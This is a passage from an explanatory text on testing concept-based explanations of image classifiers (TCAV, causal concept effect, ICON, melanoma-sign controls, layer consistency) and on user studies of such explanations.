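The association also depends on the mix of photographs. If the set contains 900 other animals instead of 100, still with savannah behind 10% of them, the classifier outputs "zebra" for 90 of the 180 photographs with savannah and 10 of the 820 without it. The association falls to 0.49, although the classifier is the same and the causal effect is still 0.

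TCAV can make the same mistake. Suppose a layer has one activation for stripes and one for savannah, each equal to 1 or 0, and the "zebra" logit depends only on the stripes activation. In the original 200 photographs, the average activations are (0.9, 1) for those with savannah and (0.1, 0) for those without. The difference between these averages is (0.8, 1), so a step in the "savannah" direction also increases the stripes activation. The logit rises for every photograph, and savannah gets a TCAV score of 1. If neither set of examples contained a zebra, the direction would be (0, 1) and the logit wouldn't change.

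### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define importance by what happens when a concept changes and everything else stays the same:

CaCE = E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 0)].

Here *f* is the classifier's output for a class, such as the probability of "zebra", and E is the average over images. do(*C* = 1) means adding the concept to every image, and do(*C* = 0) means removing it from every image. Without "do", the formula compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, which gives the association of 0.8 for savannah.

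The definition assumes that one concept can be changed alone. This fails for concepts that exclude each other, since making an outdoor scene indoor changes both concepts. The effect also depends on how the change is made. Pasting the same picture of a car into every photograph may affect a classifier differently from the varied cars in real streets.

An average can also hide an effect, as a TCAV score can. Consider the classifier that answers "zebra" for striped animals on grass and plain animals on sand. Stripes count towards "zebra" on grass and against it on sand, so their average effect is zero if half the animals are on each.

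Goyal and colleagues first tested the measure on drawings of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was colour. Because the researchers made the drawings, they could redraw each bar in the other colour and measure the true effect of colour. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

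They also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two easily confused classes because networks tended to ignore the object when the classes were easier to tell apart.

| Training images with the concept | True effect | Estimate from generated images | Association | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
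| Red in 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 50% of showers | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The comparison with TCAV is not entirely fair, because TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect. A score of 0.94 for a concept with an effect of 0.33 may only mean that the moderate effect was very consistent. The scores for colour in networks that ignore colour are clearer errors.

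### Estimating the effect with generated images

Most photographs can't be redrawn like the bars, so Goyal and colleagues generated pairs of images with a conditional variational autoencoder. This network learns to compress an image into a list of numbers and rebuild it from those numbers and labels for the class and the concept. Two images built from the same random numbers, one with the concept label on and one with it off, should differ only in the concept. The estimate in the table is the average difference in the classifier's output over many such pairs.

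A second version starts from a real image, compresses it, rebuilds it with the concept label reversed, and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images. This also works for single images. In one example, a network trained mostly on women with glasses and men without gave a face with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman". After the autoencoder removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40. But this version was less accurate on average. For the bars with a true effect of 0.58, it gave 0.30, perhaps partly because it compares a real image with a generated one.

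The generator can learn the same confounding as the classifier. If bicycles usually appear with cars in its training images, generating a bicycle may also produce a car. The paper suggests two checks. The class itself, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a label assigned at random should have none. In a test with coloured digits, the estimated effect of a random label was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, though they could still be wrong after passing both.

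### Scoring correlated concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to reduce confounding without changing any images. Their method calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, taking account of the other concepts and the true class:

1. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. Remove both from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% to what the concepts and activations have in common.
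2. Within each mix, sort the concepts by weight. Credit the first with all the variation it can explain, and each later one only with what it adds.
3. Add up each concept's credit over all the mixes. The remainder is the unexplained share.

Take the 100 zebras and 100 other animals again, and an activation that responds only to stripes. Savannah has a correlation of 0.8 with this activation, so on its own it explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation. ICON puts stripes first, which explain 100%, and savannah gets nothing. (This leaves out the true class, which here coincides with stripes.)

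Giving the shared part to the stronger concept is a convention, and it can make a concept that the network uses look unimportant. If the activation were 2 × stripes + savannah, stripes would get 95.6% and savannah only 4.4%, although savannah's weight is half that of stripes. A concept that nearly always accompanies the true class may also get too little credit, because the part they share can go to the class.

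The researchers tested ICON on simulated pictures of simple shapes. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the pictures. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them were linked to the 15 to different degrees or would have been easy to mistake for them. The researchers measured the true importance of the 15 by how much of each layer's variation came from changing them. They then compared these values with the results of eight methods in 90 trained networks, scoring the error from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong).

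| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation of an irrelevant concept with a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear classifiers gave the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, but the importance that ICON gave it hardly changed. The test suits ICON because its scores and the true values are both shares of variation. TCAV scores are not, which according to the paper accounts for part of their error.

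A second test used real photographs of skin. The researchers added the round dark frame of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and trained ten networks on the resulting images. As the frame became more common in training, its share of the total importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

The methods were also used to explain the network that had never seen the frame, for which the frame's correct importance was zero. In the images used for this test, the frame's correlation with melanoma was as high as 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the frame less than 1% of the total importance, while a measure based on a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting the frame gave it up to 12%. Two versions of TCAV also gave it substantial importance.

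Rane and colleagues list three main limits of ICON. It can miss a concept that a layer encodes nonlinearly. The unexplained share doesn't distinguish such concepts from concepts missing from the list, and ICON can't name what is missing. ICON also relies on associations, so the researchers recommend checking its findings with other tests.

### Control classifiers for signs of melanoma

Tags, frames and pasted objects are artificial. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers to detect signs that dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma. They used these classifiers to test a method that changes one sign in an image and measures the effect on the logit.

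The researchers generated the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The model also took seven numbers as input, one for each sign on a medical checklist, such as visible blood vessels or a blue-white veil. To test a classifier, they kept the starting noise and six of the numbers fixed, raised the seventh from 0 to 1, and recorded the change in the classifier's logit.

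Between 78.5% and 84.8% of the first generated images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The researchers traced this to the average colour of the starting noise, and correcting it reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

A separate model, trained on experts' labels, then measured each knob's effect on the signs. For four of the seven signs, the matching knob raised the score more than any other knob did: pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded). These four knobs also changed the scores for other signs. The pigmentation knob raised the score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and that for the blue-white veil by 7.2.

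#### Controls that were confounded themselves

The researchers first trained two control classifiers, one for pigmentation and one for the veil. Each learned to tell the quarter of images with the highest scores for its sign from the quarter with the lowest. Before running the test, the researchers decided that the matching knob had to give the largest significant rise in each classifier's logit for at least three of four sets of starting values. It did so for all four sets with the pigmentation classifier but for none with the veil classifier, so the method failed by this rule.

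The fault lay mainly in the control. A blue-white veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more for it. The top and bottom quarters therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, but by 1.22 in the score for blood vessels. A network trained to separate them could do so more easily using vessels than using the veil. The results of the image-changing method were consistent with this, as the logit rose by 4.9 for vessels and by 1.2 for the veil.

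TCAV passed the same control, but this does not count as a success because its examples of the veil came from the same scores and so had the same confounding.

#### Matched controls

For the four better knobs, the researchers built new controls from matched pairs. The images in each pair had the same diagnosis and similar scores for the other six signs, but one scored high for the intended sign and the other scored low. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the intended sign and by at most 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained four classifiers for each sign, three with a ResNet-50 and one with a vision transformer.

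| Method | Controls in which it found the intended sign |
|---|---|
| Changing the images | 16 of 16 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 |
| TCAV, from the software library Captum | 0 of 3 |
| Linear model that predicts the logit from concept scores | 16 of 16 |

TCAV failed for all four vision transformers and one of the pigmentation networks. The methods had different passing rules, so the comparison is not quite equal. To pass, TCAV had to rank the sign first in six of eight combinations of layer, concept examples and test images. The researchers attribute part of its poor result to the last layers of the convolutional networks, where TCAV scores can only be 0 or 1. Their version also averaged the activations over positions in the image, which ordinary TCAV doesn't do.

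Another possible circularity was that the scores used to match the pairs came from the same model that had supplied the diffusion model's seven numbers, so an error in those scores could make a knob and a control agree. The researchers repeated the test with scores from the model they had used to check the knobs. The image-changing method found the intended sign in all 12 controls for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation. The researchers could not test the sign for regression structures because there were only 37 matched pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50. The two scoring models had also learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may share some errors.

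The linear model's score of 16 out of 16 reflects a limit of matching, which removes most of the correlation between signs and so makes association and causal effect nearly coincide in these classifiers. They do not coincide this closely in ordinary training data. On six real melanoma classifiers, the linear model gave blood vessels the largest coefficient and regression structures a negative one. Turning the knobs gave nearly the opposite result, with an average rise of 2.77 for pigmentation, 2.17 for regression structures and only 0.29 for vessels. Both methods had passed every matched control, so the controls could not be used to tell which was right.

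Part of the disagreement seems to come from the controls used to vary the signs. Increasing the vessels also reduced other signs, including the pigment network, and a further analysis suggested that these changes hid some of the classifiers' response to vessels. The analysis didn't explain the disagreement about regression structures.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

A classifier trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses cannot learn what distinguishes a melanoma. If a method finds the same strong effects in it as in a classifier trained on the correct diagnoses, those effects are not evidence that either classifier learned anything about the disease.

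Rahman and colleagues began with one such classifier. Its largest response to any knob was 0.023 times the typical value for the melanoma classifiers, far below the researchers' limit of 0.25. But its logits were also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the researchers divided each classifier's responses by the standard deviation of its logits, the ratio rose to 0.47, so the small response had mostly reflected the small scale of the outputs.

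They then trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels. Across all 18, 13% of the tests showed a significant rise in the logit. The original passing rule would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment network. One reason is that the tests treated each generated image as separate evidence. With 64 images, even a slight but consistent response in a single network can be significant, although a network trained on differently shuffled labels might respond in the opposite direction. Eleven of the 18 also responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob, so ranking first is weak evidence that a network detects pigmentation.

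The size of the response was more informative. Increasing pigmentation raised the logit by an average of 1.01 of each classifier's own standard deviations in the six melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled ones. The 95th percentile of the shuffled classifiers was 0.88. The logit also rose in all nine melanoma classifiers retrained from new random starting points and in all six trained on another dataset. The effect of regression structures was clear in only one of those six.

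The researchers also measured the intended sign's lead over the next strongest sign. This lead separated the controls from every shuffled classifier for pigment network and vessels, and in seven of eight cases for pigmentation. For regression structures, the lead was close to zero, so those four controls had passed only narrowly.

All these results have limits. Turning a knob changes several signs at once, so any effect must be attributed to all the changes together. No dermatologist judged whether the generated images showed the intended signs, and models predicted the labels for both the knobs and the controls. The images are only 128 pixels wide. The researchers chose the matched design after the first rule had failed, and added the comparison of standardised leads after seeing results. Each control's training target is known, but its mechanism is not; a classifier trained to detect pigmentation,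 for example, may rely on general darkness.

### Classifiers whose answer is unknown

A clear failure in a known-answer test is easier to generalise than a success. One network that ignores colour and still has a TCAV score of 1.0 for colour is enough to show that a high score doesn't prove that a network uses the concept. A success shows only that the method can work under similar conditions.

The four matched controls for each sign used the same training images, so their results are not independent, and Rahman and colleagues count successes by sign rather than by classifier. At the usual 5% level, 16 independent successes out of 16 would rule out a true success rate below about 83%, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. Four out of four rule out only rates below about 47%.

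These experiments are often easier for the method than real use. Planted signals tend to be strong, and the user's list of concepts usually includes them. Matched controls have little correlation between concepts, while a real classifier may combine many weak cues that occur together. A useful control should therefore have the same design as the classifier being explained, the same kind of images and, where possible, the same correlations between concepts. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels can show how large a score can get without any real learning.

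The classifier itself still needs checking after such tests. Rane and colleagues checked a network that tried to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans and was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's attribution, though the retrained network is a different one and had fewer scans to learn from.

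Another experiment used a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the network's output to true age and less than 1% to a few other concepts together. A linear classifier ranked employment status highest after age, but a test found no significant link between employment status and the output once age and other concepts were taken into account. Age and all 30 concepts left about 22% of the variation unexplained, so the network may also use something that was not on the list.

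## Repeating the explanation with other images, examples and layers

To explain a classifier, an analyst chooses probe images, examples of each concept and a layer. If changing one of these choices changes the concept ranking for the same classifier, the difference can't come from the classifier. Repeating the explanation with other choices doesn't require knowing the correct ranking, so it works on any classifier, although a ranking that stays the same can still be wrong.

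### One classifier and two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with two parts of Broden: 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal. For each set, they fitted formulas like the one for "golf course" to the network's answers. They then listed the concepts with the largest coefficients for ten randomly chosen scenes, including these five:

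| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20K | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |
| Hardware store | shelf, merchandise, pallet, videos, box | rope, shelves, box, bottle, pole |
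| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

For eight of the ten scenes, the two lists had one concept name in common. For the other two, they had none.

Some of the difference is only in the wording, as with "shelf" and "shelves". Much of the rest probably comes from what the photographs show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images, so a formula fitted to ADE20K is unlikely to include them. Photographs of the same kind of scene also differ, as Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room.

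The names of units changed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to name 123 units in the network's last hidden layer, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. They report that 60 units received very different names, though the figure in their appendix is 69. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

A unit might respond to both things, so the researchers also looked up its score for the other name. Only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their names. This check is weak because the datasets can use different words for the same thing. All nine units in this group that Pascal named "bus" scored 0 for "bus" on ADE20K, where the label is "autobus". ADE20K named two of these nine units "car", which is a closely related concept.

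A unit can also miss the IoU cut-off for a rare concept even when its region includes every pixel of that concept. In the earlier example of a million pixels, a unit's region covered 5,000 of them. If horses covered only 100 pixels, all inside that region, the IoU would be 100/5,000 = 0.02, below the 0.04 cut-off. A unit's name can therefore change between datasets just because one of them has too few examples of a concept.

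### Two directions for one concept

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared CAVs from ADE20K and Pascal for the same 32 concepts, each present in more than 1% of the images. The CAVs worked well within their own datasets, scoring a photograph with the concept higher than one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20K and 88% in Pascal, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yet the two CAVs for a concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. (The paper's text gives 0.078 and its table 0.087; the 32 published values average 0.0875.) The similarity was highest for "ceiling", at 0.267, and slightly negative for "rock".

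Two good CAVs can differ this much when several activations carry the same information. Suppose two activations both rise when a chair is present, and one dataset gives the CAV (1, 0) while the other gives (0, 1). If a class's logit has gradient (2, −1), the sensitivities are 2 and −1, so the two CAVs give opposite results. With a gradient of (2, 1), both sensitivities are positive.

A low similarity therefore means that the rankings could contradict each other, but the researchers compared only the directions and not the rankings themselves. Schnoor and colleagues found that CAVs also vary with the random sample of photographs, so the similarity between two CAVs from different halves of ADE20K would be a useful baseline.

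Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the classifier's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on the probe images, much as they did to find the ceiling in *ELUDE*. The new layer matched 75.7% of the network's original answers when trained on ADE20K and 63.7% when trained on Pascal.

They call these figures a strict upper bound on how much of the model an explanation can account for, which is too strong because the original final layer uses the same activations and matches 100% of the answers. The figures show how much of that layer a method can recover from the probe images. By this measure, ADE20K is the better of the two, but neither is very good.

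### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The two datasets limit which concepts an explanation can use, and many of those concepts are hard for a network to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this difficulty with average precision. They sorted the images by a classifier's score for a concept, highest first. At each image that showed the concept, they calculated the share of images up to that point that showed it, then averaged these shares.

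Rare concepts get lower values, so the researchers normalised the measure as if every concept and class appeared in one image in 365. This makes the values look low. Suppose a detector finds half of all toilets and wrongly reports a toilet in 1% of the photographs without one. Its reports are correct 85% of the time if one photograph in ten shows a toilet, but only 12% of the time if one in 365 does.

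The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scenes. For the bird photographs often used with concept bottleneck models, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

The researchers also looked at the five concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition ranked as most important for each of ten scenes. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they were meant to explain. For example, "kitchen" scored 33.9%, while its concepts ranged from 24.8% (work surface) to 2.8% (doorframe).

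Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, so they doubt rankings like the one for "bathroom". Their conclusion is plausible for a class that depends on one concept, but it doesn't hold for a class that depends on many.

Suppose that each of 11 objects independently appears in 80% of bathrooms and 20% of other rooms, and that a network correctly judges whether each object is present 90% of the time. Each judgement then points to the right kind of room with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the network answers "bathroom" whenever it detects at least six of the objects, it is right 96% of the time. It therefore recognises bathrooms more accurately than it detects any one object, even though it relies only on its judgements about the objects.

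The comparison was also unequal. Every layer of the scene classifier was trained to recognise scenes. The researchers trained only a linear classifier for the concepts, on the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet, and some concepts had barely more than ten examples. They also tried features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference, so the choice of network probably doesn't explain the result.

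A linear classifier can detect a concept only if the layer still encodes it linearly. A ResNet averages each unit's activation map over all positions before its last hidden layer, so a cup in one corner of a kitchen may leave almost no trace in that layer, even if an earlier layer detected it and the network used it. A low score shows only that this classifier can't detect the concept in this layer, and the network may still have recognised it.

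Keeping only concepts that are easier to learn than the class would also give odd results. For "indoor store", it would keep "shanties" (72.5%) and remove "shelf" (4.2%). For "art gallery", it would keep "binder" and remove "drawing", "painting", "frame" and "sculpture".

The learnability scores are better evidence of whether a direction matches its concept's name than of what a network uses. "Screen door", one of the concepts for "bathroom", scored 9.6%. A direction that identifies screen doors this poorly probably responds to many other things, so a large coefficient for it is weak evidence about screen doors.

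### Different answers from different layers

A ranking can also change when the probe images stay the same. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied how CAVs differ between layers, mix with related concepts and depend on position. They tested CAVs on ImageNet and on Elements, a set of computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes. Elements lets researchers choose which colours, shapes, textures and positions occur together and which define a class.

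They call two CAVs consistent if a step along the first has the same effect, after passing through the intervening layers, as a step along the second. They prove that this can hold for every image only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For instance, many layers replace negative numbers with zero. A step of 1 then raises the output from 2 to 3 if the activation is 2, but leaves it at zero if the activation is −3, so no single step in the next layer can match both.

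One test of this used stripes in a ResNet-50. Adjusting the second direction to match the first as closely as possible still left some error. Ordinary CAVs for stripes matched each other less closely than this adjusted pair did, but more closely than random directions did.

TCAV scores for the same concept can contradict each other across layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. On ImageNet, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to them. The CAVs recognised their concepts with more than 93% accuracy in every layer of the Elements network and more than 96% in every layer of the ImageNet network, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed these contradictions.

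To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues calculate

consistency = |2 × (share of layers that score above the random CAVs) − 1|.

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence, 0.5 if three of four agree, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or less.

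Two layers can give different results for the same concept without either being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of a concept. An early CAV for "striped" might represent any striped pattern, while a later one might mainly represent striped animals. Because results can differ by layer, the claim that "stripes matter for tigers" is incomplete unless the layer is specified.

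### Directions that contain another concept or a position

In one version of Elements, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could also have other colours, so the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were slightly similar. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost identical. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

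The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and shape. A network trained on data where colours and shapes were unrelated had high TCAV scores only for those two concepts. When only triangles could be red in the training data, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles.

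However, the network may still have used red. This accuracy shows only that it could also recognise striped triangles of other colours, so red wasn't necessary. The network could have counted red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making an error, because every red shape was a triangle. Showing it striped red squares would test this directly.

A CAV can also depend on where a concept appears. In a convolutional layer, a CAV has one weight for each unit at each position. The spatial norm at a position is the length of the vector of weights there. If a layer has two units and two positions, and the CAV has the weights (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, the spatial norms are 1 and 0, so only the left half of the picture can affect the TCAV score.

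Nicolson and colleagues made such CAVs on purpose by collecting examples with stripes on only one side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" had a high score, whereas "stripes on the right" often had no significant effect. Such CAVs can help an analyst test whether a classifier treats a concept differently depending on where it appears in the image, but they are a problem when the concept examples happen to show stripes on one side and nobody has noticed.

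### The contrast images in a melanoma test

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. They tested medical signs from an expert-labelled dataset, along with three features that should not affect the diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

With random skin images as the contrast, the CAVs for medical signs identified their concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the researchers instead used images in which experts had marked the sign as absent. Many of the resulting scores were consistent across layers, and irregular signs counted towards a melanoma classification, as a dermatologist would expect.

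The CAVs themselves looked wrong, because those for opposite concepts were often more similar to each other than to any other concept's CAV. This was true of "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", although their similarity was only 0.11. The researchers attribute the similarity between opposites to the shared contrast images, and they don't trust the TCAV scores from either set of medical CAVs.

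Suppose one activation measures the amount of visible vessels and another measures their irregularity. Skin without vessels averages (0, 0), skin with regular vessels (1, 0) and skin with irregular vessels (1, 1). Subtracting the averages gives the direction (1, 1) for "irregular" compared with "absent", and (1, 0) for "regular" compared with "absent". Both directions include the amount of visible vessels. If a classifier's melanoma logit increases only with that amount, "irregular" will have a positive score even though irregularity has no effect. Comparing irregular with regular vessels gives the direction (0, 1) and the correct sensitivity of zero.

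The checks also revealed a problem with dark borders, whose spatial norms were high mainly at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAVs for all three non-medical features more accurate and their TCAV scores significant in more layers. The results for rulers were still contradictory, because rulers counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another. The CAV accuracies in those two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers had no reason to prefer either layer, so they drew no conclusion about rulers.

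Someone could also tamper with the examples. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found that altered concept images can make an irrelevant concept appear important for a class, or an important one appear irrelevant. An analyst who didn't collect the examples should therefore repeat the test with images from an independent source.

### Reliability that differs between concepts

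*ConceptSMILE* (2026) gives more detail on how reliability varies between concepts. The study used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM marked the concepts in each image, and a vision-language model answered questions about them.

The researchers blacked out parts of each photograph in 50 ways and measured how much the systems' concept scores changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly each blackout affected the relevant region and how much the score changed. They also added a date to the photographs and measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, where 1 means the explanation did not change. The table gives the range across the four datasets.

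| System and concept | Correlation with relevant changes | Overlap after adding a date |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| MedSAM, blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Vision-language model, lesions | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Vision-language model, blood vessels | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Vision-language model, optic disc | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.67 |

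The vision-language model's explanations for lesions hardly changed when a date appeared in the image, but its lesion scores followed the relevant parts of the image only weakly. A stable explanation can therefore have little connection to the evidence it names. Stability also depended on the disturbance. After the researchers added a hospital logo, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc had an overlap of at least 0.91 in three datasets but only 0.45 in the fourth.

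Small differences in the table mean little with only ten photographs per dataset. Blacking out part of a retinal photograph also creates an unnatural image. The study tested whether concept scores change with the image, which is a necessary step before asking whether a diagnosis depends on those concepts. Its faithfulness figures don't show that any concept influenced a diagnosis.

### Checks for an analyst

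An analyst should change one choice at a time so that the cause of any difference is clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, compared formulas from datasets that differed in both their photographs and their available labels. Using only the labels that the datasets share would separate the two effects.

| Check | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|
| Repeat the explanation with a second probe dataset and the same vocabulary | The ranking reflects which things occur together in one set of photographs |
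| Count how often each concept appears, and match names such as "bus" and "autobus" | A concept ranks low, or a unit gets another name, because examples are rare or labels differ |
| Retrain the final layer on the probe images and compare its answers with the original ones | The probe images are too unlike the training data to recover the classifier's behaviour |
| Test each CAV's accuracy on new images | The direction doesn't identify the concept it is named after |
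| Compute CAVs and TCAV scores at several layers | The conclusion holds for only one layer |
| Compare the CAVs of related and opposite concepts | A direction contains a second concept, or a feature that its contrast images lack |
| Replace the contrast images, for example with the opposite concept | The score comes from something both concepts share |
| Map the spatial norms, then flip the example images | The direction depends on where the concept appeared in the examples |
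| Use concept images from an independent source | The examples are biased, or someone has altered them |
| Add a date or logo, and separately cover the concept | The explanation responds to irrelevant marks, or doesn't respond to the concept |

Passing a check rules out only the fault it tests for. Two probe datasets can share a confounder. For example, if zebras stand on savannah in both, savannah may rank high each time. Photographs of zebras in zoos would be a more useful second dataset than another thousand from a safari.

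## Studies with people

A faithful ranking can still be useless to the person reading it. Suppose an explanation of the husky and wolf classifier correctly ranks "snow" first. Someone may like the explanation because it is short. They may understand it, meaning they can tell which photographs contain snow. They may also predict that the classifier will call a husky in the snow a wolf, and realise that this is a fault. Researchers have measured liking, understanding, prediction and error-finding in different studies, and good results for one don't guarantee good results for the others.

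### Using a formula to predict a classifier

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test understanding and prediction. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

Each participant in the concept groups saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. As they did this, the page updated the scores of four scenes, using formulas like the one for "golf course". The participant then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene, instead of concepts.

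| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% (± 27.7) | 64.8% (± 23.9) |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% (± 28.5) | 63.2% (± 26.9) |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% (± 24.9) | 63.6% (± 22.2) |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% (± 30.2) |

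The figures in brackets are standard deviations. People in the 32-concept group each saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set took too long.

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that people marked as present. It doesn't count false alarms, so someone who marked everything as present would score 100%. The time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 seconds with 32, so people may have checked the longer lists less carefully.

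The researchers calculated the predictions in the concept groups by entering each person's marks into the formulas and taking the scene with the highest score, rather than using participants' own final choices. They had chosen only photographs for which the formulas, given the correct concepts, agreed with the classifier, so perfect marking would have given 100%. The missing 35 percentage points therefore all come from people's mistakes in recognising concepts. For example, someone who overlooked the grass in the earlier golf-course photograph would have lowered the golf-course score from 8.17 to 5.56, and another scene might then have scored highest.

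This choice of photographs favoured the concept explanations, but their lead over the examples was small. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 8-concept group's 4.8-point lead has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the study can't show which kind of explanation works better. The fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is clearer, at 14.9 points with a margin of about 13.

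People would probably do worse with the formulas on unselected photographs. In *ELUDE*, similar formulas disagreed with the classifier more than half the time when they had to cover 16 groups of scenes, and careful marking can't correct a wrong formula.

### How many concepts are too many

The same participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. A bar chart showed what share of the classifier's predictions each version explained correctly. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while another preferred 16 because adding more barely improved correctness.

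Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend limiting explanations to about 32 concepts. Their results for time, recognition and preference support a limit, but their results for prediction don't. Participants predicted almost equally accurately with 8 and 32 concepts, perhaps because one mistake matters less when a formula has many terms. The study didn't identify 32 as a turning point. Recognition was already lower with 16 concepts, nobody did the photograph task with 64, and almost three quarters of participants preferred 16 or fewer.

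Other users may not share these preferences. The researchers think developers looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more correct. They don't expect expertise to affect the recognition results much, since anyone can look for a lamp in a photograph.

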